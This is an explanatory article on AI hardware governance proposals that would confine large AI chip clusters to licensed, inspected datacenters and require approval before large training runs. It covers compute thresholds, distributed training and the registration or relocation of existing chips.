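# Confining large AI chips to licensed datacenters and approving training runs in advance

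## The proposal in outline: where large chips may sit and which jobs they may run

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) through its hardware draw on two rules. The first requires anyone who owns a large group of specialised AI chips to keep it in a licensed datacenter that accepts inspection. The second forbids using those chips to train a large AI model until a named authority has approved the job, and bans training models above a certain size altogether. The combined scheme exists in treaty drafts, policy papers and one company's recommendations to governments. A few laws contain parts of it, but no state runs all of it.

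### Chips, training and rented computers

Most modern AI is built on neural networks rather than on a list of instructions that somebody wrote, as a conventional program is. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes these networks as very large sets of numbers, with billions or trillions of "weights". In training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes a model in this way. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

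Both activities consist of enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, much of which a machine can do in parallel. An AI chip is a processor built for that work. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and gaming consoles contain weaker versions of it. Developers of leading models use thousands at once. *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), a policy blueprint by Microsoft's vice chair and president, describes a single system near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 GPUs that Microsoft built solely for OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models.

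Two measures recur throughout the subject, and their names are confusingly alike. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures the size of the run. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of hardware. The two are related as follows:

run size (FLOP) = number of chips × speed of each chip (FLOP/s) × share of that speed in actual use × seconds

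Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at 16-bit precision. Regulators and researchers measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. A thousand H100s running at half their full speed for thirty days would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Five hundred would reach the same total in sixty days, so limiting the size of machines is not the same as limiting the size of runs.

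The size of a training run matters because it is a rough guide to what the model can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute used to train the leading models grew about 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years.

Because datacenters of this kind cost so much, many developers rent. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the operator is the firm or public body that runs the datacenter and controls access to its chips. In a cloud rental, the customer sends its job over a network and never touches the machine. The operator charges for chip-hours, which Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that it can convert into FLOP. Some developers, such as Meta, run datacenters mainly for their own use, so they are also the operators.

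### One run from start to finish

Under the full scheme, oversight begins at the chip factory, long before a developer seeks to train a model. The most detailed text for this stage is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, an international technical body would track each new AI chip through fabrication, packaging, sale and installation. States would keep a register of the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every large group, and would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's consent.

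A set of chips large enough to count as a covered cluster (in this draft, above 16 H100-equivalents) may operate only in a datacenter that the state has declared and that inspectors can enter. Scher and colleagues refer only to declared facilities, but Smith adds the idea of a licence, which would depend on such things as cybersecurity and physical security. An operator would have to earn the licence and could presumably lose it.

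Next, the developer asks to rent compute from the operator. Before granting access, the operator runs a customer check to verify who the developer is and whether it may have the compute, much as a bank must identify an account holder.

The rules depend on the size of the training run. Small runs need no permission. Runs above the run cap, which different proposals set anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, are banned for everyone, apart from any exemptions. The developer's model falls in the monitored band between small runs and the cap, so it needs run pre-approval. Under the draft treaty, the state with jurisdiction reports the planned run to the technical body and supplies the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors at the datacenter representing the United States and China confirm that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must approve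 the run in writing before training may begin, and either may refuse or ask for changes.

Approving a run does not show what the chips are actually doing, so the proposal also includes workload checks during the run. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that operators can probably use billing records and basic technical data they already hold to tell large-scale training from inference and to count the compute a job has used. Scher and colleagues, who trust operators less, add inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. The technical body may also ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and may order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

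The end of a training run is the least developed stage. Under the draft, the developer's state hands over the final model if the technical body asks for it, and the body may arrange for declared jobs to be rerun to check that the declarations were true. But the article on training requires only an advance estimate of compute, not a final total. To compare the estimate with the compute actually used, the authority would have to rely on a separate provision that lets it require operators to declare what their chips have done.

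### Why a rule about jobs needs a rule about places

The case for joining the rules starts from the fact that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict models by capability, but compute is the available substitute. In 2023, Smith similarly called a compute threshold "the best option on offer today" and hoped to replace it soon with one based on capabilities.

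A cap on compute is worth little unless someone can check it, and with present chips that requires access to the hardware. Remote methods are at an early stage, and an owner whose chips were in an unknown place could defeat some of them by not updating the chips' internal software. Inspectors therefore need to know where the chips are so they can examine them in person.

Unmonitored old chips would still matter after new chips outnumber them. Scher and colleagues rightly argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock, because a hidden cluster big enough for a forbidden run could carry it out however many other chips were monitored. Such chips could be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips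 to an owning company, but had identified the facilities that house only 15% of them. Epoch AI was looking for large sites, so a determined search would do better. Satellites can reliably pick out facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but a hundred H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container.

The proposal adds a rule about jobs to the rule about places because knowing where chips are doesn't show how they are used. The same chips can run an old model for paying customers or train a new one, and their entry in the register would be the same in either case.

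Restricting where large chips may sit also helps enforce the limits on training, because it reduces the FLOP/s available outside licensed facilities and so makes a forbidden run there very slow. Sixteen H100s, even at the faster 8-bit precision, would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which Scher and colleagues set their cap. An authority can therefore concentrate its checks on the facilities it knows about. The rules become easier to evade if developers learn to train one model across many small sites. They also weaken as better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, since the cap must then fall and the authority must find smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten identify both trends and expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of such a regime to fail.

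The argument for consolidation is about the chips that exist now, so it doesn't make consolidation necessary for ever. Scher and colleagues concede that chips could stay where they are if secure monitoring devices were built into them, and they think the most relevant estimate for developing good ones is two to five years.

They also concede a more troubling objection, that centralised computing and the monitoring of training runs could serve an authoritarian government. They reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power far more, and that narrow legal powers and multilateral control would limit abuse. The second point does not depend on the first, which persuades only readers who already believe that superintelligence is near. Readers who doubt that will consider the scheme's drawbacks much greater.

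### What the scheme leaves to other licences

Much of the public debate about licensing AI has been about licensing developers. The US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed this in 2023. Smith (2023) supported their framework in testimony titled *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, and treated the licensing of datacenters separately. A developer of highly capable models might have to assess risks, test its models before release and give notice of large training runs. A datacenter operator would have to show that its site was secure, that it knew its customers and that it could stop an AI system controlling critical infrastructure.

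A developer's licence applies to an organisation and may cover many models, while pre-approval applies to a single run. Even a developer with a spotless record would have to apply for each run in the monitored band, because neither its licence nor the operator's would authorise the run.

Permission to release a model comes after training, when the weights already exist. Smith observed in his blueprint that moving them across borders is "currently trivial". Scher and colleagues also argue for acting sooner, because once someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm in ordinary use, governments must control inference as well as training, which takes more invasive measures. A state could adopt all of these licences, and Smith favoured several of them.

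### From licensed datacenters to treaty drafts

Smith published his blueprint on 25 May 2023, a week after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked Congress to license the most capable models. Smith endorsed the request and argued that, to be enforced effectively, licensing would also have to cover the datacenters that run the models. He wanted to prevent the theft or misuse of highly capable models and to guard against the failure of AI systems that control power grids, water supplies or city traffic. For those systems, the datacenter would provide a second "safety brake" in case the first did not work. Datacenter operators would protect their sites against attack, check customers in sensitive cases and help to enforce export controls. They might also report any use of compute that looked like a large training run.

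Smith's proposal was less restrictive than the present scheme. It required notice of large runs but did not cap their size or require separate permission for each. He was also unclear about whether training had to take place in a licensed datacenter: his text mentions facilities for "testing or deployment", while a chart in the same document has "training and deployment". In September he told a Senate subcommittee that developers "would have to use licensed AI cloud infrastructure", though he still applied that requirement to the cloud on which they deploy their models. Microsoft sells cloud computing, and a duty to use licensed datacenters would favour firms that can afford to qualify. Smith did say that licences need not be reserved for large companies like Microsoft and that developers could build and license their own facilities.

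Later authors supplied the missing parts, though their aims changed. Egan and Heim worked out the customer check, with a compute threshold to exempt small users. They wanted to give the government early warning of risky models and to close a gap in US export controls that let Chinese entities rent chips they were barred from buying. They advised against a blanket ban on such rentals and preferred monitoring with narrower limits, such as restricting large amounts of compute for companies on a US trade blacklist. Heim and colleagues extended the check from the customer to the job, to catch developers who broke rules such as those under the former US Executive Order 14110 on AI. This was one of four roles they gave compute providers.

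In 2025, proposals began to aim at prevention. Aguirre called for hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI, to stop anyone from building autonomous general systems that surpass people. Al Ramiah and colleagues combined chip registries and customer checks with limits built into the hardware, and intended these measures as a "pause button" for training runs that might escape human control. Scher and colleagues added a requirement to consolidate chips and paired it with written approval of training runs, to prevent superintelligence for as long as it remains unsafe, possibly for decades.

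### Eight proposals compared

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. They listed the measures that recur in this literature and marked which proposals include each. Three of their categories correspond to the main parts of the scheme.

Only one proposal, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, includes consolidating chips into monitored facilities. Four include approval by an authority before training: the same draft treaty, Aguirre's essay, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and a study of verification by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Two include customer checks, *A Narrow Path* and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. No proposal includes all three measures, though the draft treaty and *A Narrow Path*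 each include two.

These counts need careful reading. Four of the eight works, including Harack's, study verification methods rather than set out a complete agreement, so the absence of a measure from one of them is not evidence that its authors reject it. The coding also involves judgement. Koopmanschap and Barten do not credit Al Ramiah and colleagues with a chip location registry, although that paper proposes a global registry of compute and checks on the location of chips after sale, and Koopmanschap is an author of both papers. The comparison also leaves out Microsoft's blueprint and the work on cloud providers, which are the sources of the operator's licence and much of the workload check.

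The full scheme therefore combines proposals from authors who wanted different things, and its parts do not always fit together. Smith expected developers to have "several vendors from which to choose" among the licensed datacenters, but the treaty draft would let the technical body require states to move their chips into fewer facilities whenever there were too many to monitor.

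## Which chips must be kept in a licensed facility

To confine large groups of chips to licensed facilities, a government must define which groups it has to find and which it can ignore. Scher and colleagues give the most exact definition. Their "covered cluster" is a set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents (about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) that meets at least one of three conditions: the chips are in the same place, they exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or they work on the same job over a network. A set of exactly 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is not covered.

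Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed the threshold, as do 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, a single rack of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system and, in the drafters' words, "every supercomputer". Scher and colleagues see no clear boundary between AI chips and other fast processors, so they count any hardware that its owner could configure to train or run AI, whatever the owner's purpose.

The draft lets smaller sets of chips stay where they are without monitoring, but their owners may not combine or network them into a covered cluster, rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for forbidden training. States also promise not to break up a large cluster to bring the pieces below the threshold. Chips that work on the same job count as one cluster however far apart they are, so twenty small sets in different towns that trained one model together would be an illegal covered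 cluster. An inspector who found one of these sets would still have to show that it was working with the others.

### Why sixteen

The number follows from the draft's limits on training runs. An H100 works twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer would use the faster setting and get half of the chips' full speed in practice:

16 chips × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

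At that rate, the set takes about 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, where the monitored band begins, and about two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap on training runs. The drafters consider taking two years "somewhat impractical".

The line does more to prevent training above the cap than to prevent unapproved training in the monitored band, because an owner could keep training for weeks past 10²² FLOP without using any monitored chips. The draft also sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement, and by the same arithmetic 16 H100s would reach it in 73 days.

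A lower threshold would narrow these gaps, but governments would then have to find more sites, and smaller ones. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily governments could find datacenters of 1,000 chips, and expect it to be difficult below 100. MIRI's companion post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, says a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The draft would still let the technical body lower the threshold, perhaps to 8 H100s.

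One critic on an online forum argued instead that 16 is far too low. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 16 H100s at 16-bit precision would need nearly 2,000 years to complete one. Since those runs had caused no catastrophe, the critic suggested a limit of about 64 H100s, which would need about 50 years even if better algorithms cut the required compute tenfold. The drafters replied that their agreement caps runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/500 of the largest runs, and that 8-bit training doubles the speed. Those two corrections explain the whole gap between the critic's estimate and theirs, because 2,000 years divided by 500 and then by 2 is two years.

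So the dispute is about the run cap. With 64 H100s, an owner would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. MIRI defends a cap well below today's largest runs by arguing that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and that algorithms will improve before any agreement comes into force. The 2,000-year figure is not by itself an argument against the cluster threshold, but anyone who finds the run cap needlessly strict has good reason to want a higher threshold for clusters too.

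### Training across many small sites

The two-year figure holds only for a set working alone. A hundred such sets, about $50 million of chips at 2025 prices, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 7.3 days if they could work together without losing efficiency. Scher and Thiergart (2025) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if developers can pool small clusters, governments must monitor small clusters as well.

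In ordinary training, chips continually exchange results over the very fast links inside a datacenter. Newer methods greatly reduce the traffic between sites by letting each one train its own copy of the model for a while before they combine results. Kryś and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, conclude that training may now be possible over networks as slow as typical internet connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that they also found start-ups had already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents.

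The largest published run using this family of methods is now Covenant-72B, according to Rahman (2026) in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The model has 72.7 billion parameters, and training it took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the draft's run cap. It matched the quality of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B.

Rahman tested how much further the methods might go by modelling a well-funded developer whose sites all stay within the 16-chip line and communicate over consumer-grade internet. Within two years, this developer could exceed every compute threshold the study considered. The hardware would cost under $2 million for the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for the 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act and $3.8 billion for the 10²⁶ in California's law SB 53. The first result is less striking because a single permitted set of chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years anyway.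 More importantly, Rahman's conclusion still holds with a time limit of six months.

The model discounts the raw computation twice:

useful compute = operations performed × efficiency of the network × fit of the model

Efficiency falls as sites multiply, because their copies of the model drift apart and averaging them loses some of the progress. In one scenario with about a hundred sites, efficiency is roughly a quarter, so a run that would ideally take a week would take about four. The model's size also fits the compute poorly, because a small site can hold only a limited model, and training a model for too long wastes compute. At 10²⁶ FLOP, even after allowing for the loss of efficiency, the model would be only about as good as one from a well-proportioned central run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

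Rahman's model is based on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, and it extrapolates to up to 250 times as many copies. Its results near 10²⁶ FLOP are therefore uncertain. The result for 10²⁴ FLOP is much more certain because a real training run has already gotten halfway to that amount.

Rahman, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that its 16-chip threshold is not enough on its own. Some sets of chips stay under it while holding far more memory than 16 H100s, which lets each site train a larger model. Rahman proposes a second test that would also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that an evader would then need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and that an illicit run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50% more. Barnett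 (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests lowering the chip threshold if that is not enough, though this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller goes further. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, he regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks a government could regulate it in general only by taking complete charge of the networked machines it runs on, which he calls unrealistic at best. The evidence so far doesn't support so broad a conclusion. A developer that spreads a run across hundreds of sites has to buy more chips and trust more staff than one that uses a single building. Rahman therefore expects chip registries and whistleblower rewards to work well against private developers, though less well against states, and expects little from monitoring internet traffic.

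### Thresholds stated as processing speed

Other proposals set their thresholds in FLOP/s. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's table, *A Narrow Path* requires a licence from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and forbids anything above 10¹⁹, while Aguirre's corresponding thresholds are 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰. Dividing a threshold by 9.9 × 10¹⁴, the speed of one H100 at 16-bit precision, converts it into H100-equivalents.

The table also shows how long a cluster exactly at each line would take to reach the same proposal's training limits. These times assume that the lines refer to 16-bit speed and that the developer trains at 8-bit precision with 50% utilisation, as in the calculation for 16 chips.

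| Proposal | Oversight of clusters begins | H100-equivalents | Time to reach the monitored or licensed band | Time to reach the run cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 16 | 7.3 days (10²² FLOP) | 2 years (10²⁴ FLOP) |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 101 | 3.2 years (10²⁵ FLOP) | 317 years (10²⁷ FLOP) |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,010 | 116 days (10²⁵ FLOP) | 32 years (10²⁷ FLOP) |

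Scher and colleagues' draft treaty regulates the smallest clusters of the three proposals, but its cap on training runs is the easiest to reach with unregulated clusters because it is a thousand times lower than the other two. A hundred pooled clusters, each just below the regulated size, would reach the cap in a week under the draft treaty, four months under Aguirre's proposal and about three years under *A Narrow Path*. Pooling would be harder to hide under Aguirre's proposal, however, because a hundred clusters of that size contain about 101,000 H100-equivalents.

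The upper thresholds limit different things. *A Narrow Path* would cap a datacenter at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10,100 H100-equivalents, which would forbid the largest datacenters that exist today, with more than 100,000. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre applies a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 101,000 H100-equivalents, to the rate of computation behind a model's outputs, so a facility could exceed it as long as no single AI system did. Even his lower threshold does not confine chips to a place. In an example in the essay's *Appendixes*, a cluster with fast internal links and a speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.

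Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, set a computing threshold more than 6,000 times the draft treaty's 16-chip threshold. It imposed reporting duties on single datacenters with a capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and networking at 100 gigabits a second, as the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains. Training spread over several smaller datacenters might not have met the test.

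Any fixed speed threshold covers smaller groups of chips as hardware improves. By the figures Rahman lists, each chip in a GB200 rack is about as fast as 2.3 H100s, so eight of these chips already make a covered cluster. Aguirre expects such limits to cover smaller and smaller clusters, and perhaps individual GPUs.

### Four borderline owners

A university with 24 H100s in one building owns a covered cluster, even if it uses them only for astronomy. It would have to declare the site and accept monitoring, or move the chips to a larger datacenter and use them remotely. Two departments with 16 H100s each in separate buildings would not be covered unless the campus network connected their machines at more than 25 gigabits a second. The two sets would then count as one cluster, even if no job ever used both.

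Rahman's memory test would bring in more universities. Twenty-four of Nvidia's older A100 chips amount to fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, but at 80 gigabytes each they hold 1,920 gigabytes. Rahman expects little burden on bystanders, because research workstations and single eight-chip servers fall below the memory limit. Small laboratories may therefore be unaffected, but a university that shares one cluster among many users could still exceed the limit. Enforcement for such clusters would depend mostly on registration and sales records, because satellite monitoring may miss them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite-image classifier that missed four facilities, the smallest of them apparently a small university cluster.

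The draft does not exempt gaming GPUs by name, but hobbyists own too few to be covered. If a card had a tenth of an H100's speed, its owner would need more than 160 in one place to exceed the limit. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of monitoring devices built into chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think regulators could probably exempt all consumer GPUs. They expect that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered compute, but that governments could still control the most powerful models.

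Pooling GPUs could weaken that argument. At its peak, the volunteer computing project Folding@home combined 280,000 GPUs and passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, though Kryś and colleagues warn that AI training is a very different workload and that this total doesn't apply to it. Barnett describes the extreme case, in which training needs so little compute that someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer GPU. Limits on compute would then probably be unworkable. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

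Seventeen boxed H100s on a warehouse shelf are also a covered cluster, since chips in the same place count whether or not they are connected. The draft treats even broken and surplus chips as working until the technical body has certified their destruction, which weakens the argument that boxed chips have no "effective" computing capacity, the term the draft uses. For loose chips in scattered places, states need only make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, because the drafters expect few such chips to remain once governments have catalogued the clusters. That expectation is hard to rely on, since Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million AI chips may be unaccounted for, although many of those may be in clusters.

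A company that only serves existing models must also keep its covered clusters in licensed facilities, where it may keep operating under monitoring. A smaller company might escape monitoring altogether, because, as Barnett notes, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on only a few. The draft tolerates this because its authors judge that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous, a view Barnett still held in August 2026. If someone did train a catastrophically dangerous model, he argues, governments would have to consolidate and monitor even the small clusters able to run it, many of which would fall below the 16-chip line.

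## Existing chips: registration, relocation and exemption

Inspectors can follow a new chip from the factory to a licensed facility, but the chips already sold are in their owners' buildings. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running by then, depending on how long owners took to install them.

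Governments have six options for existing chips. They can exempt them from some or all of the rules (grandfathering), register them and leave them in place, move them to licensed facilities, retrofit them with monitoring devices, buy them, or destroy them. Scher and colleagues combine several of these options in a draft treaty. Governments would register every covered cluster (a set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents), leave most large sites where they are, and move the small ones. Only sets too small to count as covered clusters would be exempt.

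### The case for exempting old chips

A wider exemption would save owners from moving their chips and governments from a difficult search for them. The case for it depends on new chips soon providing far more computing capacity than the old ones, and recent growth supports this. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year, while Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, gives 2.6-fold for a recent year. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a tenth of what all manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

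If the stock kept tripling every year, the chips sold by the end of 2025 would make up a third of it after one year, a ninth after two and less than 4% after three, even if none wore out. But an agreement might stop that growth. The draft treaty lets its governing council, which the United States and China would lead, limit chip production to what is needed to replace ageing chips and expand the stock modestly. Under such a limit, old chips would remain a large part of the stock until they wore out.

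If existing chips were exempt, they could take most of a decade to go out of use. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of Nvidia's datacenter chips at three to six years, although its *AI Chip Sales* describes the exact figures as controversial. The stock tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the chips sold by the end of that year were sold during it. Most of the stock would therefore wear out between 2028 and 2031. An exemption might keep these chips in use longer, since it would give owners a reason to keep hardware that isn't inspected.

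Even a small fraction of the old chips could be dangerous, because the danger depends on their absolute number. Suppose that 99% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 had worn out. The remaining 200,000 H100-equivalents, working as one cluster at 8-bit precision and half their full speed, would reach the draft's training-run cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 85 minutes. They would reach the much looser cap in Aguirre's essay and *A Narrow Path*, 10²⁷ FLOP, in 58 days.

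Old chips could also become more useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. If the draft's restrictions on research failed to slow this trend, an exempted chip could, after three years, do training that takes 27 such chips today. Its usefulness would grow about as fast as its share of the total stock shrank, if that stock tripled each year.

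How much this matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, point out that better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute, who stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against the risks from weaker ones. On this view, an agreement needs to govern only the most capable models of the day, and a dwindling share of old chips is tolerable. This argument does not apply to a treaty that forbids everyone to train above a fixed cap, because the cap also stops law-abiding developers from training the stronger models needed for defence.

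An exemption also needs a cut-off date, and announcing it in advance would encourage buyers to stock up beforehand. Even without stockpiling, at the growth rates above, moving the date from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026 would exempt roughly 30 to 45 million more H100-equivalents.

### Finding, listing and moving chips within 120 days

Under the draft treaty, each state has 120 days from entry into force to locate its covered clusters, list them and move them into declared facilities. The first version of the register is due by the same deadline and must also show how the chips connect to one another. States then update the register every 90 days.

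Inspectors from other states can compare chip inventories with documents, accompany domestic officials when chips move, and ask for records of who had custody at each stage. When chips later go abroad, the sending and receiving states must coordinate the route, custody and receipt with the technical body, in addition to the usual 14 days' notice and approval. In an emergency, an owner can move the chips first, and the technical body checks afterwards that the transfer took place as reported.

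Owners who want to destroy chips must use an approved method under supervision, which ends in a certificate of destruction. They also need permission to salvage or resell the parts. The register would be unreliable if owners could remove chips from it just by reporting them as scrapped.

An owner's obligations depend mostly on the size of the site. A datacenter with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can generally stay where it is, under private ownership, once it has monitoring equipment and adequate physical security. If the building cannot be made secure, the chips must be moved elsewhere. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents must move into larger facilities. Scher and colleagues give no rule for sites between these sizes, so the treatment of those sites would presumably depend on how many locations the technical body could monitor.

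After a move, owners still own their chips and use them over a network. Scher and colleagues do not think this is overly onerous, because cloud customers already work this way. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But relocation would be harder than this comparison suggests, because those companies chose to rent, whereas a hospital may have bought its own machines to keep patients' data in the building. The receiving datacenters might also have to build more capacity first, and 120 days is a short time for construction.

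### Starting with the largest sites

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a slower process that begins with the largest clusters. These are the easiest to find and could break the training limits soonest. The deadlines closely follow the time that a cluster of each size would need to reach the draft's run cap:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering clusters of this size |
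|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

On the first day, all owners of covered clusters would have to report them, and domestic and international staff would go to the major datacenters to stop anyone from removing chips. Over the next ten days, officials would trace other large clusters through server vendors' sales records and interviews with people who build and maintain datacenters. Small clusters would be moving into secure facilities by day 100. The authorities would then spend the rest of the two years looking for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents.

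The timetable assumes that, before the agreement takes effect, governments will already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and will have prepared buildings and trained staff to receive relocated chips. Without that work, the early deadlines look unrealistic.

The appendix's staged schedule also conflicts with the treaty text, which requires states to find and consolidate every covered cluster within 120 days. The two are partly compatible, because the appendix expects owners to have reported all covered clusters by day 100 and reserves the later search for undeclared ones. But a government still searching in good faith on day 121 would breach the treaty. Negotiators could avoid this by writing the stages into the treaty.

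Scher and colleagues concede that a staged process gives states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret datacenters. They compare it with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The early duty to report reduces the risk, since owners who did not report their chips would be breaking the law from the start, even if officials took two years to find them.

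### How many existing chips could governments find?

Most of the world's AI chips have well-known owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips, Epoch AI did not trace 4.5 million to a particular company. A July 2026 study by Koopmanschap and Barten attributes 1.12 million of those to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, so Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million are unaccounted for.

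They call these units chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is probably different, because a new chip can count as more than one H100 and an older one as less than one.

Epoch AI uses public evidence to estimate how many chips five large designers have sold, drawing on their revenue, company statements, analysts' reports and press coverage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* then divides the chips among buyers by similar means. Most of the sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An error of a tenth in the world total would be 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the number that may be unaccounted for, so subtracting known chips from the total cannot show how many are missing.

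The count also leaves out smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract chips that have worn out. Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips from its figures for China, although Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought in between 100,000 and a million H100s. If the world total includes those chips, it lists them under the wrong owner.

A government could do much better than Epoch AI by requiring owners to report their chips and checking these reports against sales records from manufacturers and server vendors. Aarne and Petrie expect such a census to achieve very high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips and already keep records for export controls. They add that governments might press companies to falsify records, so a census could never prove that no secret state datacenter existed.

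Inspectors need to know the address where chips are kept, which the owner's name does not reveal. National figures do not provide it either. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, but these shares do not show where the chips are within each country. When documents do not give an address, inspectors have to look for the building itself.

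Koopmanschap and Barten explain that satellites can identify undisguised sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel.

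Electricity records also become less useful for finding smaller datacenters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 datacenters worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, which is roughly what 100 H100-equivalents consume, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount. Some cryptocurrency mines and factories draw the same steady load as a datacenter, so even large, constant demand is only a reason to look more closely.

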